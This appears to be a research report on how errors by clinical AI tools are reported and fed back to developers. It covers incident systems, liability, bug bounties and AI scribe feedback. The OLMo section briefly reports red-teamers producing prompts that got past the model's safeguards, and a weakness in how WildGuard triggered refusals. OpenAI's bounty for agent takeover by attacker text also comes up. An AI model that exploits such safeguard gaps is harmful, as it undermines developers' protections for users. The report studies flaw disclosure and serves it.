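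Investigators then reconstruct the event. They check whether the source data were missing, outdated or contradictory, whether the hospital had approved the tool for this use, and whether existing monitoring should have caught the problem. They trace the risk from the patient's data, through the output, to what the clinician understood and did. In the warfarin case, this would show whether the stop order never reached the model or the model misread it. If the vendor cannot supply the version or the logs, the review goes ahead, and the panel records the gap as a weakness that the hospital may need to correct.

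The panel classifies each case by its trigger, its mechanism, its effect on care and the corrective action. In one of the examples, a new patient with rheumatoid arthritis asks for a refill of methotrexate, 10 mg daily, as printed on her pill bottle. Doctors prescribe methotrexate weekly for this disease, and taking it daily can be fatal. Her earlier records give no frequency, and the model recommends the daily refill. Mui and colleagues classify the case as follows:

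| Part of the classification | Methotrexate case |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Incomplete medication records and a pill bottle with a daily dose |
| Mechanism | The model deferred to the bottle and did not recognise the danger |
| Effect on care | An unsafe recommendation that could cause severe harm if the doctor accepted it |
| Corrective action | An automatic check on methotrexate frequency, verification of the medication list, a warning when outside records are incomplete, pharmacist review, and monitoring of similar refills |

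Each action gets an owner and a deadline. Separating the trigger from the mechanism is useful because they need different fixes. Better record transfer would have prevented this case, but the model would still rely on the label the next time a bottle was mislabelled.

Two clinicians classified five such cases independently and agreed on all 20 judgements. Their agreement is only weak evidence that the scheme is reliable. The raters' initials match those of two of the paper's authors, and the cases are short illustrations in which a general-purpose model makes a clear mistake. Real cases will have missing logs and several plausible causes. Mui and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested the scheme prospectively.

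Even so, a completed case file would be much closer to training material than a MAUDE report, because the clinician's form includes a field for the safe output. For methotrexate, the entry lists what the answer should have done: identify daily dosing as a high-risk error, recommend verification before the refill, and flag possible toxicity. This list could be used as a rubric almost unchanged, but fine-tuning would require someone to write the full answer.

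### Designing a reporting system

Two papers consider how to design reporting for general-purpose AI models, which people use across many fields. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compare systems in nine industries where accidents can kill. They argue that a designer must first choose between learning from failures and holding someone accountable for them. Few systems do both, because people are reluctant to send a regulator information that could get them fined.

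That choice affects whether reporting should be voluntary. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues propose a hybrid in which the main AI developers must report a narrow set of severe events, while users and other companies may report anything else. Wei and Heim also see a place for both mandatory and voluntary reporting, but suggest that learning and accountability may need separate systems. Incident laws such as California's SB 53 require developers to report to the state, so the information goes from the developer rather than to it.

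It also matters who receives the reports. American pilots and other aviation workers report safety problems to NASA, which cannot punish them because it does not regulate airlines. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. But only 23 of 800 railway companies joined a similar scheme, also run by NASA. A neutral recipient is evidently not enough if companies see little benefit in joining.

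People also tend to complain to whoever is closest. In a European poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers with a product problem told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. In health care, the closest organisation is the hospital, which may buy software from one company that uses another company's model. The hospital would then have to pass a report to the software company, which would have to pass it to the company that can change the model's weights.

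Gailmard and colleagues propose sending reports through existing agencies where possible, so failures of AI medical devices would go to the FDA. This would save effort and avoid duplicate systems, but doing it without changing the forms would be a mistake because MAUDE records so little about AI.

Anonymity can encourage people to report, but investigators cannot ask an anonymous reporter for details. Confidential reporting, in which the recipient knows the reporter's name but keeps it private, suits model training better because an engineer may need to ask the clinician what the correct output would have been.

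Gailmard and colleagues want mandatory reporting to start with severe events, because broad criteria can make serious reports hard to find among minor ones. Wei and Heim put more weight on near misses, citing a hospital study in which 82% of reported incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. A regulator with few staff has good reason to start with the worst cases, but a developer looking for examples to learn from would lose most of them if only severe events were reported. The warfarin error would be among those lost if a pharmacist caught it in time. Developers would therefore depend heavily on the voluntary half of the hybrid for these examples.

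Vague or badly written reporting rules make evasion easier, whatever the threshold for reporting. When some American states exempted encrypted data from their breach-notification laws, companies did not report breaches in which thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

### What discourages reports

Doctors worry that a report could be used against them. In a survey published in 2005, which Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law kept the other side in a lawsuit from obtaining the reports through discovery. A doctor who reports an AI error in a note they have already signed also documents that they missed it.

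Contracts often leave the risk with doctors and hospitals. Ratwani told Healthcare Innovation that contracts for electronic records typically hold vendors harmless, and saw the same pattern emerging with AI. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, describes an Alabama case over a death that involved software used to screen for heart abnormalities. The developer was not held liable because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors.

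In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to protect physicians when an AI product injures a patient despite being used as intended. An issue brief from the association assigns separate responsibilities to physicians, developers and health care organisations, according to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026). Legal protection would remove one reason physicians have not to report AI errors, but it would not by itself keep their reports out of court. It could also make developers more afraid of being sued. Wei and Heim note that firms that expect litigation may deliberately keep fewer records, and without those records engineers cannot reconstruct a failure.

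A more direct remedy is a safe harbour, a rule that protects people or companies from penalties if they report promptly and have not been wilfully negligent. Gailmard and colleagues recommend one, and Joyce and colleagues ask policymakers to consider the idea for health care. A safe harbour would do less to reduce blame within the hospital. ECRI's *AI Use in Diagnostic Care, Rural Care Access* (2026) ranks a culture of blame eighth among the year's patient safety concerns.

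The time it takes to report an error is a simpler obstacle. The clinician's form for a morbidity and mortality review has twelve fields, including one for published evidence that the output was unsafe. Duke's flag takes a second to tick, but it carries almost no information unless software attaches the input and output. Price observes that hospitals also have little to gain from sharing what they find. Some technology companies, by contrast, pay outsiders to report flaws.

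The most common reason AI errors go unreported is probably that nobody notices them. Ratwani described a simulation in which physicians answered patients' messages using AI drafts. When a draft contained an error, 75% of the physicians missed it. If clinicians noticed a quarter of errors in real work and reported a tenth of those, they would report only one error in 40. Legal protection and shorter forms could increase the share of noticed errors that clinicians report, but not the share of errors they notice.

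The American College of Radiology runs a registry that automatically gathers outcome data on certain AI tools from participating hospitals and sends each hospital an analysis of its own results. Because no one has to file a complaint, the registry can reveal patterns that no individual radiologist noticed. Finding errors this way is easier in radiology, where a later scan or diagnosis often settles what an image showed, than for summaries or notes, which may have no outcome to check them against.

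### Whether reports reach the developer

Most of these channels have no general duty to inform the company that could retrain the model.

| Channel | Must anyone tell the developer? | What the developer would receive |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital incident system | Only about deaths and serious injuries involving a regulated device, unless a contract requires more | Whatever the hospital sends |
| Patient safety organisation | No | Usually general findings without identifying details |
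| MAUDE | The manufacturer files most reports itself | The device, the event and the outcome, often with gaps |
| ECRI's network | No, but ECRI sends hazard reports to manufacturers | A description of the problem and recommendations |
| Morbidity and mortality review | No, but the panel can refer a case to the vendor | Potentially the input, the output and an account of a safe answer |

The device rules come closest to requiring that error reports reach model training. A hospital must report a death to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and a serious injury to the manufacturer, which must then investigate. Neither the hospital nor the manufacturer has to supply the model's input or a corrected output. Everything else depends on the contract between hospital and vendor. Joyce and colleagues recommend that the two agree on a process for reporting and fixing safety problems, but the recommendation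 isn't binding. Even a vendor that received the complete warfarin record would need permission to train on it.

Recalls are the clearest sign that problems found after approval lead to changes in medical AI, but they provide little evidence of how much reports influence those changes. By August 2024, companies had recalled 43 of the 903 devices that Ren and colleagues studied. For 22 of these, the researchers found no report in MAUDE and no safety notice from the 18 European countries they searched. Recalls were more common among devices with reported problems, but the study recorded only whether a report existed, so some reports may have come after the recall. A recall may also end in a software fix, a new label or withdrawal, none of which has to involve retraining the model.

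Regulation can also slow the last step, because a manufacturer that retrains an approved device may have to submit the new version to the FDA. It can avoid a separate submission for each update if the FDA approves in advance a plan describing the future changes and how the manufacturer will test them. According to Price, the FDA asked for public comment in September 2025 on how companies should incorporate user feedback into model updates, which suggests that the agency had no settled method. Bettelheim reports that AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants the FDA to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk.

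There is no published evidence that a report made through any of these channels became training data. ECRI announced its AI channel just after opening it and gave no example of a report that had led to a repair. Babic and colleagues describe manufacturers' investigations but no case in which one led to retraining. The most promising route may be inside hospitals that build their own tools. Duke developed some of its more than 100 algorithms itself, and Joyce and colleagues note that the technical owner of an in-house tool is commonly one of its developers. A flagged report can then reach someone inside the hospital who is able to retrain the model, though Joyce and colleagues describe no case at Duke in which this happened.

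## Bounties and flaw disclosure

A bug bounty is a company's standing offer to pay outsiders who find security flaws in its software. Reports go directly to the company that can fix them. Most of the reporting channels open to clinicians don't guarantee this.

### How a software bounty works

A company running a bounty first publishes a scope, which lists the products and kinds of flaw it will pay for. X, formerly Twitter, accepts only vulnerabilities that affect the security of its sites and apps. Companies usually also offer a legal safe harbour, a promise not to sue people who test their systems in good faith. Researchers want this protection because breaking into a system can be illegal even when they mean to help. Anthropic makes this promise in its May 2026 bounty policy but reserves the right to decide who acted in good faith.

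Anthropic pays a bounty only if its staff can reproduce the flaw from the researcher's report. If two people report the same flaw, it pays for the first reproducible report, and it pays a single bounty for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause. HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other companies, advises them to treat a later report as a duplicate, or pay much less for it, if a fix already planned would also resolve it.

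Staff next judge how severe the flaw is. Many use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which turns facts such as whether an attacker needs a password into a score from 0 to 10, and more severe flaws earn larger bounties. Engineers then fix the flaw, and the researcher may publish the finding after a delay that keeps attackers from exploiting the flaw before it is fixed. When Google researchers found a way to make ChatGPT reproduce its training data, they told OpenAI privately and waited 90 days before publishing (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024, *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*). Many flaws also receive a number in a public catalogue, so that other organisations can check whether they use the affected software.

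### When the flaw is a behaviour

Engineers can usually establish whether a security hole exists, but a language model is expected to make some errors, so the question is how often. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter. One missed message is of little use to the filter's maker, but a simple method that reliably gets spam past the filter is worth reporting. They define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's documented intent and scope. The developer therefore has to state in advance what the model is for and, ideally, how often it may fail. One of their sample statements allows malware-detection software to miss one in ten malicious programs.

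Suppose a vendor states that at most 1% of its summaries list a discontinued medicine as current. A clinician who finds one such summary has found an expected error. If she checks 100 randomly chosen records and finds four, she has evidence against the vendor's statement, because a system with a 1% error rate would make four or more errors in 100 summaries less than 2% of the time. But if she had checked 400 records, found four errors and reported only the 100 records that contained them, her full results would be consistent with the vendor's statement. Her report therefore needs to include all the summaries she checked, including the correct ones. A vendor could also decide that some errors are unacceptable even once, and then a single case would be enough to show a flaw.

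Duplicate reports are more useful for flaws in a model's behaviour than for security holes, where a second report seldom helps engineers. If a second hospital reports that a model recommended the same outdated medicine, that is evidence that the error is common. A bounty that pays only the first reporter discourages people from supplying this evidence.

Repairs are also less certain. Cattell and colleagues note that a software flaw usually has a clear remedy, whereas fixing a model may mean retraining it, changing its architecture or redefining its purpose. To show with 95% confidence that the error now affects fewer than 1% of summaries, engineers would need to see about 300 summaries in a row without it. Cattell and colleagues want developers to turn the evidence from each accepted report into a regression test and run it periodically. They also want reports in a structured format that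 developers can add directly to their training and test data.

Developers and reporters will sometimes disagree about whether a behaviour is a flaw. Cattell and colleagues propose an independent panel to hear appeals, which could examine confidential data that the developer won't show the reporter. They also propose extending a model's scope to any use that becomes common, even if the developer never listed it. This would help clinicians who use a general-purpose chatbot for medical work.

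Secrecy is harder to justify for ordinary errors. Anthropic asks researchers not to tell anyone else about a vulnerability until the company gives written permission. This is sensible when attackers could exploit the flaw, but a doctor who finds that a summariser lists discontinued medicines needs to warn colleagues immediately.

### Twitter's bounty for algorithmic bias

In September 2020 Colin Madland, a white doctoral student, posted on Twitter that the site's image-cropping software favoured his face over a Black colleague's. Other users ran their own tests, and the posts spread widely. The software chose which part of a photo to show using a saliency model, trained on records of where people look first in a picture. Twitter's researchers investigated and found that the software tended to favour women over men and white people over Black people. In May 2021 the company began showing standard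 photos uncropped on phones, according to a Twitter post that Machine Learning Times republished.

Twitter (2021) then ran a bounty, releasing the model and the cropping code and inviting anyone to look for further harms between July 30 and August 6. It asked for both quantitative and qualitative evidence. According to Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes* (2021), entrants could earn more points for explaining clearly how the bias would hurt people, showing harm to more than one marginalised group, and finding a problem that affected many people.

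Sasha Costanza-Chock of the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, criticised the awarding of points for the number of people affected, telling Tech Brew that small groups often suffer the worst harms and that this rule would discourage research on bias against transgender people, for example. Twitter's staff also found the scoring inadequate, and added honourable mentions for entries that had important findings but low scores.

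About 32 entries arrived, most of them in the final hours, and the staff had less than 48 hours to assess them. First prize went to Bogdan Kulynych, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, who found that the model favoured young, slim and light-skinned faces. Other winners found that it rarely chose people in wheelchairs and that it favoured English text over Arabic in memes. Tech Brew (2021) reported that the prizes totalled $7,000. Kulynych told TNW (2021) that there had not been enough time for rigour and that his winning entry had many limitations.

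Twitter responded by using the cropping model less rather than retraining it, and had begun that change before the bounty contest opened. The contest uncovered more biases, but unpaid complaints in 2020 had prompted the investigation. Rumman Chowdhury, who led the team behind the contest, hoped it would become a permanent programme, but Twitter had announced it as a one-off. A similar finding would not qualify for X's security bounty unless it affected security.

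### An open bounty on a language model

In August 2024 the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory, let visitors to the DEF CON hacking conference test its language model OLMo. It offered $10,000 in bounties for evidence that the model contradicted its documentation. The organisers had deliberately filled that documentation with claims too ambitious to be true. Over two days, 495 people filed 200 reports and earned $7,400 (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, *To Err is AI*, 2024). The software logged every prompt and answer, so nobody could leave out the cases in which the model had behaved well.

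The judges asked whether each flaw was important, well supported and contrary to the documentation. They sent most reports back at the first stage, most often because the report showed a single example of a known problem. To keep people interested, they began to pay $50 for a good single example and $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. Participants then produced many prompts that got past OLMo's safeguards, and the judges stopped paying for these at the end of the first day. One security engineer, who at first submitted only single examples, later documented systematic failures and earned $2,350, almost a third of all the money paid.

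Some of the failures had more than one cause. OLMo ran alongside a second model, WildGuard, which screened for harmful requests. The judges found that when WildGuard detected one, the system prompted OLMo again with an instruction to refuse, instead of blocking the answer. Retraining OLMo on these reports would not have fixed that weakness.

The finding closest to professional work came from a participant with a background in policy research and testing neural networks. OLMo's documentation could be read as supporting legal advice, and the participant showed that the model readily gave it and that some of it was wrong or invented. The institute responded by stating in the documentation that OLMo was not for legal advice. McGregor and colleagues argue that this change makes responsible users much less likely to repeat incidents in which lawyers filed briefs citing invented cases. That seems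 optimistic, since a lawyer with a question may never see the documentation. McGregor and colleagues also expect later versions of OLMo and WildGuard to benefit from the reports, but they describe no retraining.

### What a standard flaw report would contain

OLMo's testers had the judges in the same room to explain what a good report needed. Elsewhere, people reporting flaws have to work out which form to use and what to put in it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. The systems required between four and about 20 fields, and only three allowed anonymous reports. Developers told the researchers they need to know the model's version and how the person accessed it, because the same model may run on a website, through a programming interface or inside another company's product. Most forms have a field only for the model's name,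 or leave the other details to an open text box.

The researchers built a free reporting tool, also called FLARE-AI, with six required fields and up to 30 in total. It first asks whether harm has already occurred, whether someone could exploit the flaw maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which needs separate handling. The answers determine which further questions appear. If a pharmacist had caught the warfarin error in time, the report might look like this:

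| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reporter (required) | A clinician, with contact details if they choose to give them |
| System (required) | The summarising product, with the model and version if known |
| Classification (required) | A hazard, since nobody has been harmed and no attacker is involved |
| Description (required) | The summary listed warfarin 5 mg daily as current, three weeks after apixaban replaced it |
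| Impact (required) | Possible physical harm: serious bleeding if the patient took both drugs |
| Time (required) | When the summary appeared |
| Session identifier (optional) | A code that helps the developer find the original exchange in its logs |
| Steps to reproduce (optional) | An artificial record with the same sequence of orders, and the instruction used |
| Statistical evidence (optional) | Four errors in 100 randomly chosen records |
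| Disclosure (optional) | The clinician has told the hospital and has no plans to publish |

A clinician could fill in the required fields in a few minutes. The optional fields are more useful to an engineer, but they take much longer, and the session identifier may be available only to the hospital's technical staff. The required fields don't include the correct summary, which is the part most useful for training, though academic researchers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted suggested a field for the behaviour the reporter expected.

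The tool's main advantage is that one submission can reach several organisations. When a reporter names a model, the software suggests sending the report to the model's developer and to relevant security agencies and incident databases, and the reporter decides who receives it. The clinician could send the warfarin report both to the company that sells the summariser and to the company that trained the model inside it. If tests showed the same error in three developers' models, the clinician could send the evidence to all three, which matters because Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. Reporters can also download the finished report and send it themselves, in which case the tool stores nothing.

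Routing makes privacy more important, since a patient's record attached to such a report could reach half a dozen recipients. This is another reason to attach an artificial record instead. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and several organisations have committed to connecting to the tool. Longpre and colleagues leave open whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs, a question for future research.

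### What companies pay for in 2026

Anthropic's bounty covers the company's infrastructure and code but excludes hallucinations and other problems with what its models write. The company still invites people to email it about safety issues with enough detail to replicate them. Anthropic promises to acknowledge vulnerability reports within three business days but sets no deadline for replying to emails about safety issues.

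Google also has a bounty program for its AI products. The top standard reward is $20,000, for attacks that alter a victim's account or data, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Hallucinations do not qualify, as TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* explains, and Google asks people to report them through the feedback buttons in its products.

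OpenAI comes closest to paying for reports of harmful behaviour. In March 2026 it added a public safety bounty to its existing security bounty (OpenAI, 2026). The new programme covers actions by agents, AI systems that act on a user's behalf, if those actions could plausibly cause material harm. An agent that reordered the discontinued warfarin might qualify. A summary that listed the drug would have to qualify under a clause for other flaws. OpenAI considers these case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The remediation condition is difficult to meet when the cause of the flaw is unknown.

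For one category, in which an attacker's text takes control of an agent, OpenAI also requires the behaviour to occur at least half the time. This threshold is reasonable for a deliberate attack but would exclude most ordinary errors. A summariser that lists a discontinued drug in one record out of ten is dangerous, but the error would be too infrequent to qualify.

Developers also pay people to defeat their models' safeguards, but those programmes concern deliberate misuse. Anthropic's and Google's bounties therefore do not cover ordinary mistakes reported by a doctor, lawyer or teacher, and OpenAI is unlikely to pay for such reports.

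Few results have been published. SecurityWeek reported that Google had paid more than $430,000 for vulnerabilities in AI products by the time it launched its dedicated programme, but that figure does not show how many reports Google received or how many flaws it repaired. The OLMo event is the most fully reported, with numbers for participants, reports and payments and a public record of changes to the documentation.

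### Whether to pay for ordinary errors

The best argument for paying is that good evidence takes work. Checking 100 summaries against the original records could take a clinician days, and few would do it unpaid on top of their job. Chowdhury told TNW that people had investigated biased algorithms for years without reward. Small payments may also improve the evidence by keeping people going long enough to learn what a good report requires. McGregor and colleagues believe that the security engineer at DEF CON would have given up without the early $50 payments, though this is only one person's experience.

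Critics could object that most of the reports at the same event concerned ways around OLMo's safeguards, although the documentation made claims about many ordinary uses. Rare, dramatic flaws are more satisfying to find, and a company that ranks reports by severity will usually pay more for them, even though a common error in medication lists could cause more harm in total. The sponsor can correct some of this through its rules, as the judges did when they stopped paying for single examples of bypassed safeguards. It could also pay for ordinary errors from a separate budget and base the reward on how often the error occurs and how much harm it could do.

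Security specialists also have an advantage over other professionals because they know how to document a flaw, and bounty platforms favour people with a record of successful reports. McGregor and colleagues recommend this filter because it reduces the judges' workload, but it would put a doctor with one excellent report behind an experienced hacker. A hospital or professional association could vouch for its members instead. The judges would need to change as well. At DEF CON they could consult legal experts, and McGregor and colleagues suspect the judges coped partly because the participants had such similar backgrounds. They advise developers who cannot judge reports in a field to consider prohibiting people from using the model in that field. A company that sells software to hospitals can't do that for medicine, so it would have to hire clinicians to judge the reports.

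Payment attracts bad reports too. Some participants at DEF CON made claims that their own data contradicted, and Anthropic warns that it may close false or purely theoretical reports written by AI. Requiring proof keeps these out, but it also excludes the clinician who noticed a real error and has no time to reproduce it. A bounty is therefore a poor substitute for a simple reporting button. It would work better as a second stage, after a developer has received several brief reports of the same error. The developer would then pay practitioners to measure how often the error happens. It should pay them for their time whatever they find, because someone paid only for failures has little reason to look for evidence that the model works.

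## Feedback on an AI note-taker at a Californian hospital system

Many doctors at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) use an AI scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. If the draft is wrong, they can type a comment in the same app. This is easier than submitting to a bounty or filling in an incident form, because they don't have to gather evidence or classify the fault. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* examined how often doctors left comments and what they wrote.

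### Comments and a survey

UCSF offered its outpatient clinicians optional AI scribes from Abridge and a few other vendors. Researchers from UCSF and the University of California, Berkeley, analysed the comments that physicians left in the Abridge app between June 1, 2024 and October 9, 2025. In that time, 470 physicians used the app for 50,123 consultations, and 55 of them commented on a total of 467 notes (0.93%).

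Each comment concerned one note. To learn what physicians thought after using a scribe for some time, the researchers also analysed 428 answers that 279 physicians gave to open-ended survey questions. Only 50 of these physicians used Abridge, so the survey is weak evidence about that product, but complaints were very similar across scribes.

Some physicians in the survey found the notes accurate and said they needed little editing, and some thought they made fewer mistakes with the tool than when they typed while listening. Others had to edit heavily, and described invented diagnoses and examination findings, wrong immunisation records, and confusion over who was speaking when several people attended. Neither source shows how often any of this happened.

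### Sorting the comments

The researchers used software to group the comments. Sentence-BERT turned each comment into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for comments with similar meanings, and BERTopic grouped the comments whose numbers were similar. The researchers then read the groups and removed those unrelated to safety, which contained 77 comments in all. These included general praise, sentence fragments such as "two things:", and 22 comments praising the scribe for getting the "s" right in "restless legs syndrome".

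They then ran the grouping again on the remaining 390 comments. The repeat was worthwhile, because the first attempt had set aside 148 comments as noise even though they clearly included safety problems. The second attempt produced eight groups:

| Subject | Comments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug names, doses or instructions | 72 | 18.5% |
| Missing details in sleep medicine | 67 | 17.2% |
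| Wording, misspelled names and wrong pronouns | 61 | 15.6% |
| Missing parts of discussions, such as the risks of surgery | 59 | 15.1% |
| Statements or medical history attributed to the wrong person | 37 | 9.5% |
| Formatting and organisation | 34 | 8.7% |
| Missing or misplaced information in the assessment and plan | 32 | 8.2% |
| Missing diagnoses, or plans for problems nobody had discussed | 28 | 7.2% |

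Some of these are only loosely "safety-related", although a misspelled name can sometimes be dangerous. Without the groups on wording and formatting, medication errors would make up 24% of the comments instead of 18.5%.

The researchers also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to summarise the comments. It did reasonably well, especially once the software had grouped the comments. But one summary gave "Ziopatch" as an example of a misspelled drug name, when the Zio Patch is a heart monitor. A hospital using such summaries would still need someone to read the original comments.

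### Five physicians wrote most of the comments

The researchers think the sleep-medicine group mostly reflects one sleep specialist who commented often, rather than the scribe being especially bad at sleep medicine. A dermatologist could have encountered just as many errors without reporting them. One physician wrote 151 of the 467 comments, almost a third, but the paper does not identify this person as the sleep specialist.

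To limit the influence of such people, the researchers tried keeping only each physician's ten most typical comments. They considered the attempt a failure because the groups became no clearer and a sleep-medicine group remained. However, that group had 13 comments, so at least two physicians must have written them, unless the software put some in the wrong group. The scribe probably did leave out details that sleep specialists need, but this does not establish how often it did so compared with its other faults.

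The findings also depend on few people. The limit affected only five physicians, yet it cut the 390 safety-related comments to 101. Those five kept 50 comments and everyone else had written 51, so the five had written about 339 of the original 390, or 87%. The medication finding holds up better than the sleep medicine finding. With the limit in place, medication errors accounted for 21 of the 101 comments, a slightly larger share than before.

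### Errors that physicians correct without reporting

A physician who sees a wrong dose can correct it in seconds and sign the note. Writing a comment takes longer and doesn't help the patient in the room. As the San Francisco researchers point out, a draft that gets no comment isn't necessarily right. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that clinicians often revise names, doses and details of tests in AI drafts. Some of those edits probably correct errors, and others may add something the physician knew but did not say aloud.

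Surveys suggest that errors are much more common than comments. *Ambient AI in primary care*, a 2026 survey of British general practitioners, found that 44% of those who used AI scribes reported errors in 10–30% of the documentation. About half considered the errors minor or insignificant. If 10% of the San Francisco notes contained an error, that would be about 5,000 notes, and the 390 safety-related comments would cover at most 8% of them.

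An audit of other scribes points to an even lower reporting rate. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial products and found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of the notes. At that rate, about 15,700 of the San Francisco notes would have contained a failure, and physicians would have commented on 2.5% of those. This estimate is rough because the products had no access to a patient record, which might have prevented some of the errors. Still, a reporting rate of a few per cent would be similar to that for drug reactions.

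Reporting may also decline as a tool becomes routine. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an AI assistant that 28 physicians at a European university hospital tried for a month before 1,028 people began to use it. Feedback fell after the trial, which Yuksel takes as a sign that routine use discourages voluntary reports. The 28 physicians may also have been keener than later users. The San Francisco researchers saw no strong tendency for physicians to comment mainly on their earliest notes.

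### Errors that physicians do not notice

Physicians can report only the errors they see. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes how Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 messages from fictitious patients, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained errors. Between 13 and 15 of the physicians failed to deal with them adequately, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. Medical Economics reports that all but one "sent" at least one reply containing an error. Raj Ratwani of MedStar Health has said that 75% of physicians missed an error, probably referring to this simulation. The simulation was too small to give a precise rate for daily practice.

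A trial in a children's emergency department suggests that the chance of catching an error depends heavily on its type. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports that doctors there prepared some discharge documents from templates and others from AI drafts. They edited 48 of the 58 AI drafts, removing 18 of 22 statements that the model had added without support but correcting only 6 of 22 abbreviations that it had expanded wrongly. A wrong expansion may read well, while an invented statement looks out of place to someone who knows the patient. The assessors judged that none of the discrepancies left in the final medical records had serious consequences.

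A developer who used the physicians' edits in this trial as implicit feedback would get 18 examples of unsupported statements that a model should not make. But 16 of the 22 wrong expansions remained in the signed documents, and a model trained to imitate those documents would learn to repeat these errors.

### Correcting for unequal reporting

Suppose an AI scribe writes the wrong dose in 500 notes and leaves out the risks of surgery in another 500. Physicians report 10% of the wrong doses but only 1% of the missing risks, perhaps because a wrong number is easier to spot than a missing paragraph. The hospital then receives 50 comments about doses and 5 about surgical risks. If it ranks faults by the number of comments, it will conclude that wrong doses are ten times as common as missing risks. If a developer turns each comment into a training example, the model will be trained on ten times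 as many examples about doses as about surgical risks.

When the reporting rates are known, the correction is simple. The hospital divides the number of comments by the share of errors that physicians report:

Estimated errors = comments / reporting rate

Wrong doses: 50 / 0.10 = 500

Missing surgical risks: 5 / 0.01 = 500

Each comment about a dose now counts as 10 errors and each comment about surgical risks as 100. Statisticians call this weighting by the inverse of the reporting rate. A developer could use the same weights in training, but five examples would then represent 500 failures, and those five might be unusual.

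Large weights also magnify random variation. A hospital that expects five comments could easily get three or eight, and with a weight of 100 its estimate would be 300 or 800. If nobody reports a fault, the estimate is zero whatever the weight.

The larger difficulty is that hospitals seldom know the reporting rate, the share of errors that physicians report. Calculating it requires the total number of errors, which is what the hospitals were trying to find out. The rate also differs from one physician to another. The hospital would have to assume that the errors of the 415 physicians who never commented resembled those of colleagues who did.

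The hospital could estimate how many notes contain each fault by auditing a random sample. Suppose the scribe had written 50,000 notes and each fault affected 1% of them, or 500. Reviewers would compare 1,000 randomly chosen notes with recordings of the consultations, since they can't tell from a note alone what the scribe left out. They would expect to find about ten notes with each fault, which implies 500 in the full set. The 50 comments about doses would then mean that clinicians reported 10% of those faults, and the 5 about surgical risks that they reported 1%. With only ten cases of each fault, the 95% interval around each estimate of 500 would run from about 240 to 920.

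The audit has already shown how common each fault is without using the comments. The hospital can then use the reporting rate to interpret new comments without repeating the audit every month. This works only while physicians' reporting habits stay much the same, so the hospital would need to audit again from time to time, and certainly after publicity about a fault or a change to the comment form.

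*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025), another study at the same university, evaluated GPT-4's summaries of 100 randomly chosen emergency visits. Of these summaries, 10% contained inaccuracies, 42% contained hallucinations and 47% left out relevant information. GPT-4 is an old model, and it summarised records instead of conversations, so these rates do not apply to Abridge. But 100 random visits were enough to estimate how often each kind of error occurred, which could not be estimated from the comments on 50,123 consultations.

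The result of an audit depends on what the reviewers count as an error. Fox and colleagues had AI models review a sample of possible errors twice, once with strict instructions and once with lenient ones. The strict reviewer confirmed 9.3% of them and the lenient one 79.0%. The share of sampled notes containing a failure was 28% under the strict standard and 97% under the lenient one. A physician checked nine of the cases rejected under the strict standard and judged all nine to be genuine failures, so that standard excluded some real errors.

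This uncertainty also affects any reporting rate. If 97% of the San Francisco notes counted as faulty, the 390 comments would cover only 0.8% of the faulty ones, because the total would include many notes with faults too trivial for a physician to report. A hospital should therefore decide before the audit which errors matter enough to warrant a comment.

### Aggregated individual reporting

The San Francisco study put part of a broader proposal into practice. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue that anyone affected by an AI system should be able to report a bad experience with it. Whoever runs the scheme would combine the reports over time to work out how the system behaves, and certain results would lead to action.

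Many existing schemes lack the middle step of looking for patterns across reports. The US consumer finance regulator passes each complaint to the bank, which must reply. This may help the customer, but nobody has to check whether many customers have the same problem. By contrast, US officials search reports of problems after vaccination for safety signals, as they do with drug reports. Analyses of the vaccine reports helped to show that heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination was mainly a risk for younger men. Dai and colleagues criticise bug bounties for a similar reason, because companies usually resolve each report separately.

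A developer that runs the scheme can inspect its own logs and change the system directly, but it can also ignore embarrassing results or keep them secret. An outside charity or regulator is more independent, but it sees little beyond the reports, and charities often struggle to keep such projects funded. Hospitals cannot retrain a vendor's model, but they can press the vendor to act and advise their own staff on how to use the product. Dai and colleagues give the example of a hospital that finds an AI scribe makes errors with medicines that patients must take on a schedule, then informs the company and issues guidelines to clinicians.

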